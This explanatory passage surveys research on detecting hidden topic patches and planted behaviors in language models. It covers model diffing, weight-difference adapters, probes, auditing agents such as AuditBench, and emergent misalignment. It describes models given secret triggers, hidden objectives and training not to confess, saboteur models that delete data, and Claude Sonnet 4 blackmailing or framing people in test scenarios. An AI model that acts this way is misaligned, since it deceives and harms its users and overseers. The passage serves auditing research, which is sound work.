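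They then measured how much this helped a GPT-5-based agent identify what 33 fine-tuned models had learned when the agent had no hints about the subject.

| What the agent had | Found the broad subject | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Internal differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Internal differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The black-box agent did well mainly on models whose answers openly showed what they had learned, such as those trained to play a word-guessing game. The agent was based on GPT-5, and a newer one might do better. It had a harder task than someone who already suspects Ostrey, since it had to find the subject as well as test it.

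The internal method can also work without the version from just before the patch. For ten of the models, the researchers instead used the original model from before any post-training, and the agent did about as well. So the narrow training could still be detected among the changes that turned a text predictor into a chat model.

However, the models were unusually easy cases because their fine-tuning data was about a single subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent reliably found even the broad subject.

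Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results on mixed data. Their method compares the scores that two versions give to every possible next token in ordinary web text, and counts which tokens' scores fine-tuning raises most often. A model trained on baking may give "cake" a higher score in a text about something else, even if it never writes the word there. The method beat the activity-based one at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. On a model with many biases that researchers had deliberately planted through training, a single pass found words related to about a third of them.

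The method needs the scores for all possible tokens (grey-box access), but not the models' internal activity. The two versions must also split text into tokens the same way.

### Reading the change in the weights

Another approach is to examine the weight changes directly. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of fine-tuned models, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes such a model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

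On 100 new models based on Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5. Without the adapter, the models' answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The tester in these comparisons didn't know the code, so the models were unlikely to reveal anything.

The adapter couldn't identify what triggered the behavior. Goel and colleagues trained another version to report the secret code, and it got none of the 100 right on any of the five models. Adapters also didn't work well on models given other kinds of training. One trained to name favorite topics scored only 1.25 on models trained on news stories. A tool like this might name Ostrey as the subject of a patch without revealing which requests trigger the hedge, and it might fail altogether if nobody had trained it on models with hedges.

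Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, applied a related method to released models, in which nobody had planted a behavior for them to find. They found the directions in which post-training had changed the weights most, then looked for real conversations that produced extreme activity along those directions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, many of these conversations concerned Chinese ideology, so Zhong and Raghunathan concluded that the model's post-training data contained such material.

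This would help to explain Qwen's steered answers, because it points to post-training as well as the initial text. But the keyword counts are weak support. The Chinese word for "socialism" appeared in 15 of Qwen's selected conversations, compared with 11 for the American model OLMo and 10 for Llama. The phrase "Party Central Committee" appeared in five for Qwen and one for each of the others. With more than 4,000 conversations per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Like model diffing from answers, the method can only find behaviors that come up in the conversations the researchers supply.

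OLMo's results are more informative because its training data is public. Many of its selected conversations were requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Zhong and Raghunathan traced this pattern to ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations in which such requests happened to be common. Without access to the data, an outsider might have guessed that the developer had trained OLMo for this task on purpose. So even a specific change that clearly comes from post-training may not reflect a decision about that topic.

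Internal comparisons can also produce false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that fine-tuning can change how a model represents a concept it already had, and that some methods then report the concept as new. Even if a feature really is new, the model may not use it when it answers. The review recommends treating features that seem to exist in only one version as hypotheses to test.

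### Why a perfect probe can mean nothing

Researchers who have a model's weights but no earlier version sometimes use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity to predict something about the prompt, such as whether it is politically sensitive. In Frank's study of Chinese censorship, probes separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 controls with 100 percent accuracy in all nine open-weight models he tested. This does not necessarily mean that the developers trained the models to detect these subjects.

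Frank found that the same kind of probe also perfectly separated prompts about food from prompts about technology. When he shuffled the political labels at random, so that there was nothing to learn, the probe still reached 100 percent accuracy at almost every layer of Qwen3-8B that he checked.

The reason is geometric. If three points on a sheet of paper don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate them however they are labeled. Each of Frank's 48 prompts was a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where a flat boundary can do the same for almost any 48 points.

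A better test uses prompts that the probe hasn't seen. Frank trained probes on five of six political subjects and tested them on the sixth. At each model's best layer, the probes were 94 to 100 percent accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels were about 50 percent accurate on unseen prompts. So the models represent political sensitivity as something these subjects share.

Even that isn't evidence of a patch. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also recognized political content, but it refused none of the political prompts in English and only about 6 percent in Chinese. Likewise, a probe could tell requests about Ostrey from requests about Pellam in any model that knows the two names, even if the developer never patched it.

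### Recovering the subject from ordinary answers

Recent work suggests that training can sometimes leave traces in answers to unrelated questions. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, made 36 fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model from 18 datasets. The datasets covered medicine, programming, mathematics, languages other than English, and stories. Each version answered 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine."

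A classifier using only the text of the answers identified the area correctly for 23 of the 36 versions, or 64 percent, where guessing would give 20 percent. It was never trained on versions that shared a dataset with the one being tested, so it had to recognize medicine in general, for example, rather than one particular collection of medical questions. Accuracy was 61 percent using internal activity and 42 percent using summary statistics of the weights. The result for the weights may be low only because those statistics left out useful information.

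The methods had different advantages, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure to detect the assumption about female users. Rane's classifier had learned from dozens of labeled fine-tunes of the same model, and it only had to choose among five very different areas. It could use slight shifts in vocabulary or length that nobody would have described as a behavior. It could also work with prompts that didn't mention the subject, as long as the answers differed in some way.

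With only 18 datasets, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42 to 86 percent. Rane also used only one model, which is tiny by current standards at 0.8 billion weights, and trained each version on a single dataset. To use the method on the model from Ostrey's developer, a tester would have to fine-tune many copies of it with known patches, which is impossible if the weights are secret and the developer offers no fine-tuning service. And a classifier that can recognize medical training is still far from being able to single out one parcel carrier.

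## How often auditors find planted behaviors

When a tester reports that a developer patched its model on Ostrey, nobody outside the company can check the claim, so a detection method could be wrong every time without its users finding out. Researchers therefore try their methods on models with planted behaviors, which they trained in deliberately. They can then measure the hit rate, the share of planted behaviors that a method finds. If they also include models or topics with nothing planted, they can measure the false-alarm rate, the share of these clean cases that the method flags.

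### From four human teams to an automated investigator

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an early blind test, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the models that guide reinforcement learning, even in ways users wouldn't want. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective. Three found it, and the team that failed was the only one limited to prompts and answers. That is discouraging for outsiders, but it is one team's result on one model. The test is also hard to repeat, because people who have heard the answer can't take part again.

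Researchers can run an automated auditor as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that one such agent found seven of ten planted behaviors. With only ten behaviors, the true hit rate could be from about 40 to 89 percent.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. It has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviors in four versions each. The models don't normally admit to their behavior when someone asks about it. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, show up in almost every conversation. Others are closer to a narrow patch:

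- One model expresses skepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation.
- One slightly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.
- One gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.
- One withholds information from users who might harm animals.

The investigator is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that doesn't know which behavior it is looking for. It questions the target, keeps a log and maintains a list of hypotheses. At the end it cuts the list to ten at most, and another model checks whether any of them matches the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set. The tools fall into four groups:

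| Tools | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Set a system prompt, send messages and hold long conversations |
| Black-box tools | Write the start of the model's answer, have the model write the user's message, have it continue plain text without chat formatting, or read the results of Petri, an automated auditor |
| Black-box tools with a second model | Have another language model write many varied inputs for one of these tools, and run them all |
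| White-box tools | Read or alter the model's internal activity |

### What the investigator found and missed

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the planted behavior in about 37 percent of audits. It did best with a second model's help, exceeding 50 percent whether the target wrote user messages or continued plain text. White-box tools gave mixed results. The researchers later corrected a fault in some models' training data and reran the experiments. The rates changed, but black-box tools with a second model still did best overall.

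Detection rates differ widely between behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary chat reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because nearly every answer contained them. It often missed the preference for Russia and the praise for Anthropic's staff, because the behavior never appeared in the investigator's chats. For much the same reason, model diffing missed the planted assumption that the user is a woman. A patch on one parcel carrier would probably also be hard to detect.

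The skepticism about AI regulation shows how much the tools can matter. On one version of that model, the results were:

| Tools | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 of 16 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words | 14 of 16 |
| Starting the model's answers, with a second model | 15 of 16 |
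| Continuing plain text, with a second model | 15 of 16 |

Access to the internals helped a great deal here, but the investigator did just as well without it. This was one of the easier versions of the models, though. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest version and 22.2 percent on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

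### Why a second model helped

On its own, the investigator often used a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. When it could write the start of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. A second model supplies 20 or 100 varied inputs at once. If one input in 30 brings out a behavior, ten inputs would have a 29 percent chance of revealing it, and 100 inputs would have a 97 percent chance.

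The target can also reveal what triggers the behavior. When the model that praises Anthropic's staff wrote the user's side of a conversation, it produced lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic". The investigator could then compare how the model treated users from different companies. With this tool and a second model, the investigator found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

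Most outsiders can't do this with a commercial chat model, because the service adds formatting around every message that users can't remove. They can still have a second model write hundreds of ordinary prompts. The closest tool in AuditBench is Petri, which holds conversations based on a stock list of scenarios. Giving the investigator Petri's results lowered its success by 5 points on the easiest version of the models. Most of those scenarios were about sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviors, so a list about companies or political topics might do better.

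Seeing the evidence wasn't always enough to identify a planted behavior. One model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for a tendency to please the user. Someone who reads a kind sentence about Ostrey could similarly decide the model is just polite.

A 2026 study of narrow planted loyalties found most black-box tests uninformative unless the auditor already knew what to look for. A tester who already suspects Ostrey therefore has a much easier task than AuditBench's investigator. The 37 percent rate doesn't apply to that tester, and nobody has measured how often such a tester succeeds.

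### Ten guesses and no clean models

AuditBench's scores are a poor measure of false alarms because all 56 models have a planted behavior and an audit succeeds if any one of up to ten guesses is right. With ordinary chat, about 37 of 100 audits would succeed. If the investigator always made ten guesses and only one per success was right, about 37 of its 1,000 guesses would be correct, or less than 4 percent. Some of the other guesses might describe real quirks of Llama that nobody planted, but a tester who published the whole list would still make many false accusations.

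In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of an internal Claude model. Three sabotaged work for Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and two were clean. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher, who had two hours to identify the saboteurs, labeled all five models correctly.

The automated auditor's own reports and scores revealed only one of the three planted behaviors. The auditor had usually flagged the individual conversations that showed a planted behavior, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid them. Averaging would hide a narrow patch in the same way, so a tester should read the strangest answers as well as check the averages.

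Two clean models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Even an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all clean models would clear both one time in four. The saboteur models were also relatively easy to catch because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide the sabotage.

Comparing each planted model with a clean twin is a fairer test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five such pairs for *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The planted behaviors, such as leaving out an obvious safety warning, appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. The researchers tried ten methods of getting the models to reveal these behaviors, collecting 100 answers from each model per method. The clean twins seemed to show the behavior as often as the planted models did, so these methods would not have helped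 a tester tell them apart.

Kane and colleagues then trained a small part of each model's weights on a few hundred examples of the suspected behavior. The planted models learned the behavior faster than their twins. In principle, a tester could use this to check whether a model learns to defend Ostrey more readily than Pellam. But the tester would need a specific behavior in mind and control over which weights the training changes. Kane and colleagues also say they haven't established how often the method misses a behavior or reports one that isn't there.

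### Are planted behaviors too artificial?

Hit rates on planted behaviors may not carry over to real patches, partly because researchers usually plant a behavior by training the model on little else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* concludes that this narrow training made the traces artificially strong, and that realistic post-training would leave weaker and more scattered ones.

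Planting a behavior can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares models that show a planted behavior about equally often but differ greatly in how well they converse. It warns that a method's results on a damaged model may not generalize. A damaged model can give an auditor clues that a commercial model wouldn't. In a check of some smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen, about 15 percent of completions mentioned the fictional AI model or company from the models' training data, often in response to prompts unrelated to AI.

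Some models barely show the behavior planted in them. Kane and colleagues wanted to use the Qwen versions of AuditBench's models, but only seven of 13 passed a preset check that they clearly showed the behavior. An auditor who reported no planted behavior in the other six might have been right. But all 56 Llama models behind AuditBench's main results showed their behavior well above the original model's rate.

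Some of these problems make planted behaviors easier to find, but at least one makes them harder. AuditBench's models were given extra training not to confess, which a developer making an ordinary correction about parcels would have no reason to add. So a real patch could be easier or harder to find than a planted one, and a hit rate from AuditBench is at best a rough guide to how often auditors would find real patches.

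### Models with real restrictions

One reply to the objection is to test methods on behavior that developers put into released models for their own reasons. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this with two Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. These models often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes give correct ones, so they must have some of the relevant knowledge.

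The researchers built the test set as follows:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, 960 in all.
2. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept 100 of the questions with the least accurate answers. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, which answers such questions accurately, answered each one 20 times. Software extracted the individual facts.
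4. A fact counted as true if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and another model confirmed it. This left more than 1,500 facts.

They could then count how many of these facts a model mentioned or contradicted. Removing the chat formatting and letting the model continue plain text was among the best ways to get true answers. It was also among the best tools in AuditBench, so AuditBench's ranking of tools is probably not just a product of artificial training. Showing the model examples of truthful answers and training it further on honesty in general also worked well, but no method removed all the false answers.

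This test of patch detection has a serious gap, because Casademunt and colleagues know which answers are false but not why. They describe the models as trained to censor, which is plausible, but Waight and colleagues showed that state-scripted news in the initial training text can also bias a model's answers. A method could score perfectly on these 90 questions and still be unable to tell a patch from a bias learned from the news.

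Auditors can check their findings against a model's training data when that data is public. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a search method on Tulu-3-8B, whose public safety training data covers 36 topics. They wrote the start of the model's answer so that it would continue with a list of forbidden topics. For each new term, they had the model write six requests and then answer them. If it refused at least half, they counted the term as refused and used it to search for more.

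Within 1,000 prompts, the method found about 30 of the 36 topics. Asking the model for a list found about 28. Both missed some topics that don't sound sensitive, such as users sharing a dream. We know what the developer intended because the topics are in the training data. But 16 are broad safety subjects like misinformation and privacy, which anyone would think to check. The other 20 are kinds of request, such as incomplete questions or questions about the model's personal preferences, and none is as narrow as a single company. Rager and colleagues report only hits for this test, not false alarms.

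### From a flagged topic to a probability

Suppose a test flags Ostrey. The probability that the developer really patched the topic depends on three numbers: the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of topics that have a patch to begin with, called the base rate. These invented figures assume that 5 percent of topics have a patch, and that the test catches 60 percent of patches and wrongly flags 10 percent of other topics:

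| | Patched | Not patched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| All topics | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 flagged topics have a patch, so the probability for a flagged topic is 24 percent. A topic that the test doesn't flag still has a 2.3 percent chance of a patch, down from 5 percent. In general:

P(patch | flag) = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

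Here b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Raising the hit rate from 60 to 90 percent would increase the probability only from 24 to 32 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 2 percent would increase it from 24 to 61 percent. False alarms therefore matter more than misses when patches are rare, but the largest tests have measured only hits.

Chance regularly produces false alarms when a tester checks many topics. A lawsuit, a system prompt or a habit from the initial training text can also make the test flag a topic that the developer never patched, and collecting more answers won't remove false alarms of this second kind.

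The base rate matters just as much. With the original test, a flagged topic has a 6 percent chance of a patch if the base rate is 1 percent, and an 86 percent chance if it is 50 percent. Official rules justify assuming a high base rate for a Chinese model's answers about Tiananmen, but the tester should assume a very low one for a parcel carrier picked at random. Evidence outside the answers, such as Ostrey suing the developer, can justify a higher estimate.

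### What a second sign adds

The easiest way to add a second sign is to use odds. A base rate of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. The first test flags 60 percent of patched topics and 10 percent of others, so a flag multiplies the odds by six, giving 6 to 19, or the same 24 percent. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, a flag from it raises the odds to 36 to 19, or 65 percent. A third such flag would raise the probability to 92 percent.

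Two tests are independent here if, among unpatched topics, a false alarm on one doesn't make a false alarm on the other more likely, and, among patched topics, a hit on one doesn't make a hit on the other more likely. An asymmetry, an unrequested hedge and a refusal to remove the hedge are not three independent tests if the asymmetry is that the model hedges more about Ostrey than about Pellam, because the first two then count the same sentences twice.

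The refusal adds some evidence, because a model can hedge and then delete the hedge without objecting. But the refusal often has the same innocent causes as the hedge. A system prompt that makes the model defend Ostrey may also make it keep the defense when the user asks to remove it.

Suppose 30 of the 125 flagged topics have a patch, and the model refuses to remove the hedge for 27 of those 30 and for 57 of the other 95. A topic that is flagged and also draws a refusal then has a 32 percent chance of having a patch (27 out of 84). A tester who assumed the two signs were independent would have estimated 65 percent.

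Evidence is stronger when it comes from signs with different sources of error. For example, a leftover habit can cause both a hedge and a refusal to delete it, but it is a poor explanation if the March version shows neither. The comparison with the March version still isn't fully independent of the other signs, because news about a lawsuit could produce the whole pattern.

Researchers could treat the three signs as one test and measure its error rates directly, instead of multiplying the signs together. They would plant hedges on some topics, leave similar topics alone, and count how often all three signs appear in each group. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for hedges.

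## What a patch shows about generalization

Suppose a tester is fairly sure that Ostrey's developer trained its model to add the reassuring sentence, and the model adds it only for Ostrey. This boundary may reveal something about generalization, which is how far what a model learned in training carries over to prompts it never trained on. People can draw opposite conclusions from it.

### Two readings of a sharp boundary

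On one reading, the boundary shows that the model learned a local rule without the reason behind it. Perhaps the developer thought that criticism of a company should also mention what the company does well. A new employee who heard that reason while writing about Ostrey would also apply it to Pellam. If the model doesn't, it has learned only to add a sentence when Ostrey is named.

The opposite reading is based on experiments in which training on one narrow subject changed a model's behavior almost everywhere. If training usually spreads like this, a patch that stops exactly at Ostrey needs explaining. The developer may have kept the change from spreading by adding hundreds of paragraphs about other carriers that contained no reassurance. The boundary would then be due more to the developer's careful work than to any weakness in how the model learns.

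The tester also needs some idea of the developer's reason before calling a boundary too narrow, because the reason itself may be narrow. If a court had ordered the developer to mention Ostrey's satisfaction figures in any criticism of Ostrey, the reason would apply only to Ostrey, and a model that had learned it perfectly would still treat Pellam as before.

### A test at four distances

Whichever reading is right, the tester can measure where the behavior stops by sending prompts at increasing distances from those the developer probably trained on. Suppose a user's request for a paragraph about Ostrey's late birthday parcels went viral in April, and the June version of the model hedges when it gets the same request. The tester could then try:

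1. The exact prompt: the viral request, word for word.
2. A paraphrase: the same complaint about Ostrey in new words.
3. A sibling topic: the same complaint about Pellam or another carrier.
4. A distant topic: criticism of something unrelated, such as a museum's opening hours.

These invented hedge rates show how often the June version would hedge, depending on which of three things it learned. The March version hedges 10 percent of the time at every distance.

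| Prompt | Memorized answer | Topic rule | General policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 38% | 39% |
| Sibling topic | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Distant topic | 10% | 10% | 36% |

The rates for the exact prompt are the same in every column, so repeating the viral request doesn't show what the model learned. A memorized answer mostly disappears when the wording changes, and a topic rule mostly stops applying when the company changes. About 35 answers at each distance are enough to detect a drop from 40 to 12 percent, by the sample-size formula used earlier. Detecting the topic rule's slight effect on other carriers, from 10 percent in March to 14 percent in June, would take about 1,030 answers per version, so many testers would miss it.

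The tester should try both a complaint about Pellam's lateness, which shares the viral request's subject, and a complaint about Ostrey's logo, which shares its company. A rule about late parcels would affect the Pellam complaint, and a rule about Ostrey would affect the logo complaint.

Variants of the grape juice questions given to GPT-3 were a small, informal version of this test. The tester's paraphrases may again be close copies of prompts that the developer trained on. Generalization across a whole topic is easier to judge. For example, memorized answers can't easily explain why Chinese-developed models refused requests across 18 policy topics.

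The test measures how far a behavior extends, but a behavior can extend widely without the model having learned the reason for it. To check for the reason, the tester can use requests where the reason and the topic call for different answers. Suppose the developer wanted to stop the model from repeating unsupported accusations of theft. The tester asks for an unsupported accusation against Pellam and a well-documented complaint about Ostrey. A model that had learned the reason should hedge only about Pellam. A model with a topic rule would hedge only about Ostrey, and one with an indiscriminate habit would hedge about both.

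### Fixes that worked mainly on the test

Some of the best evidence that training can stay local comes from Anthropic's attempts to correct its own models. In fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of further training to stop this:

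| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good decisions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good decisions and better reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

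The first attempt trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a dilemma much like those in the test and never took the bad option. This reduced misbehavior surprisingly little. For the next attempt, the researchers generated answers under extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect rules, and removed those instructions before training. In these transcripts the assistant again made acceptable decisions, but it discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and the model trained on them misbehaved far less.

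Training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In the test at four distances, this would look like a large effect close to the training data and a much smaller one far away. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, though, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

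In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only helped think it through, which is quite unlike an AI agent deciding whether to blackmail someone. Training on this data matched the best result on the test with about 1/28 as much text, and did better in the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is better teaches a model more than showing the action. This fits the view that a patch can teach a rule without its reason. But the answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways. Misbehavior rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, and that step could have improved several things at once. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

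In another of their results, which resembles a matched pair, Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The effect of its safety training seemed to depend partly on the name of the character it was playing, even though the reason not to sabotage research was the same.

Other evidence from Anthropic is less specific, a general assessment rather than a measured rate. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads Anthropic's interpretability work and has seen far more of its training than any outsider.

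Targeted training can also generalize well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which probably discouraged fixes that worked on only one. A developer who wants to stop a single embarrassing answer has less reason to look for a broad fix.

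A narrow fix is sometimes the right one, so a narrow patch may show only that the developer considered the problem narrow. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a specific problem, such as a single trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They objected to doing so for blackmail because they saw blackmail as a symptom of a wider problem.

### Bad code and bad advice

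The best-known evidence that the effects of narrow training spread is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that these models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The controls show that the spread depended on both the insecure code and the context in which the model learned to write it. The spread didn't occur in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for harmless educational purposes.

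Later work found similar effects with other kinds of training. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, linked it to training that removes a model's refusals in a narrow area, which is close to a topic patch.

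*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that surveyed experts did not expect training a model to misbehave on one subject to make it misbehave in general. The paper found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training subject, but that misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution.

An earlier research update with nearly the reverse title, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how to keep the damage local. The researchers wanted models that gave bad medical advice and behaved normally otherwise. They added a penalty for changing the model's behavior in other areas. In simplified form, training then tries to minimize:

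total loss = loss on the medical answers + λ × change on other subjects

The loss on the medical answers falls as the model reproduces the bad advice more closely. The change on other subjects is a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original ones. A larger λ penalizes this change more heavily. With this penalty, the models gave bad medical advice but didn't respond harmfully to general questions on other subjects.

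If the same is true of Ostrey, a sharp boundary suggests that the developer did something to create it, such as training on ordinary answers about other carriers. But a kind sentence about a parcel company may not spread the way harmful advice does. Models learn a lot about malicious behavior from their initial training text, so fine-tuning may only need to strengthen an existing pattern. There may be no equally strong pattern for defending Ostrey, in which case the hedge could stay limited to Ostrey even if the developer did nothing to contain it.

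### How quickly the effect fades

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread, and the main explanations predict different results at different distances from the training data. One explanation is that the model takes on a malicious persona, in which case it should behave badly on most subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier safety training, so the damage should be greatest where that safety training had changed the model most. A third possibility is that the effect fades as prompts become less like the training data.

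Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found strong evidence of fading. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, for 12 combinations of model and data. They then tested each one on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. Before the fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt was from the training data:

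distance(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), c)

Here a(x) is the original model's internal activity at the end of prompt x, and c is the average activity for the training prompts. The distance is zero when a(x) and c point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1.

Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 means harm always falls as distance rises and 0 means no consistent trend. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning and not from the prompts alone.

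The correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. They also reported the layer with the strongest result in each model, though many other layers showed the trend. For the three sets of bad advice, but not the insecure code data, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which may explain part of the effect.

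Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage was broad but uneven. They could predict the scores on individual questions from a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning.

These results show that training can affect distant subjects and still have its largest effect on similar ones. A tester who finds a hedge rate of 40 percent for Ostrey, 20 percent for Pellam and 12 percent for a bank shouldn't have to choose between a topic rule and a general policy. The developer may have trained on Ostrey alone, with the effect fading as subjects become less similar to it.

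The distance measure could also help testers choose prompts, since two testers might disagree about whether a bank or a bus company is closer to a parcel carrier. To test a closed model, a tester could calculate the distances in an open model, but would have to assume that both models represent the subjects similarly.

Generalization depends on the format of the training examples as well as their subject. Li and colleagues rewrote training examples so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. Models trained on the code format were misaligned about half as often on average. So if the hedge disappears when the tester asks for a bulleted list about Ostrey instead of a paragraph, the developer may have trained only on paragraphs. The tester should change the format and the topic separately.

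Even the length of the answers can mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few examples of good behavior seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately, mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length. After making the lengths similar, the researchers could make models misaligned, correct them and make them misaligned again. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is much more brittle than earlier reports implied.

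*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also warns that researchers who test only the fine-tuned model can mistake faults it already had for effects of the training. The paper therefore measures the change from the original model on eight kinds of misbehavior, and compares each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one. For Ostrey, this means running the March version at all four distances too. The paper also cites evidence that scores for emergent misalignment can shift substantially with the choice of judge.

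### Warnings that teach what they warn against

Training can also teach the opposite of what a developer wants. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a small Llama model on several kinds of text about vulnerable code, each mixed with clean code. The model then answered new programming requests:

| Training data | Answers with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7% |
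| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings not to use it | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Indirect mentions, such as in stories about hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made little difference. The model trained on them also reproduced the warning text in every answer, so it seems to have learned that warnings and bad code occur together. Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context, not why it follows.

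The experiment is small. All the rates are consistent with only 30 answers per row, and with so few, the direct examples could be up to about 27 points more harmful than the ones with warnings. The reproduced warnings also allow a kinder interpretation, since the model labeled the bad code as bad, although it still wrote it.

Warnings about false facts can fail in a similar way. In one experiment, researchers trained a large Qwen model on documents about invented events, such as a pop singer winning an Olympic sprint. They added statements before and after each document saying that the story was false. The model accepted the claims in 2.5 percent of its answers before training and 88.6 percent afterwards. Models mostly learned the truth when the denial was in the sentence itself, as in "he did not win".

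This is consistent with the insecure code experiment, where a harmless educational purpose prevented emergent misalignment. That experiment measured whether bad behavior spread to other subjects, whereas Enkhbayar measured whether the model repeated the behavior it was trained on. A model could learn to write flawed code from labeled examples without becoming malicious in general.

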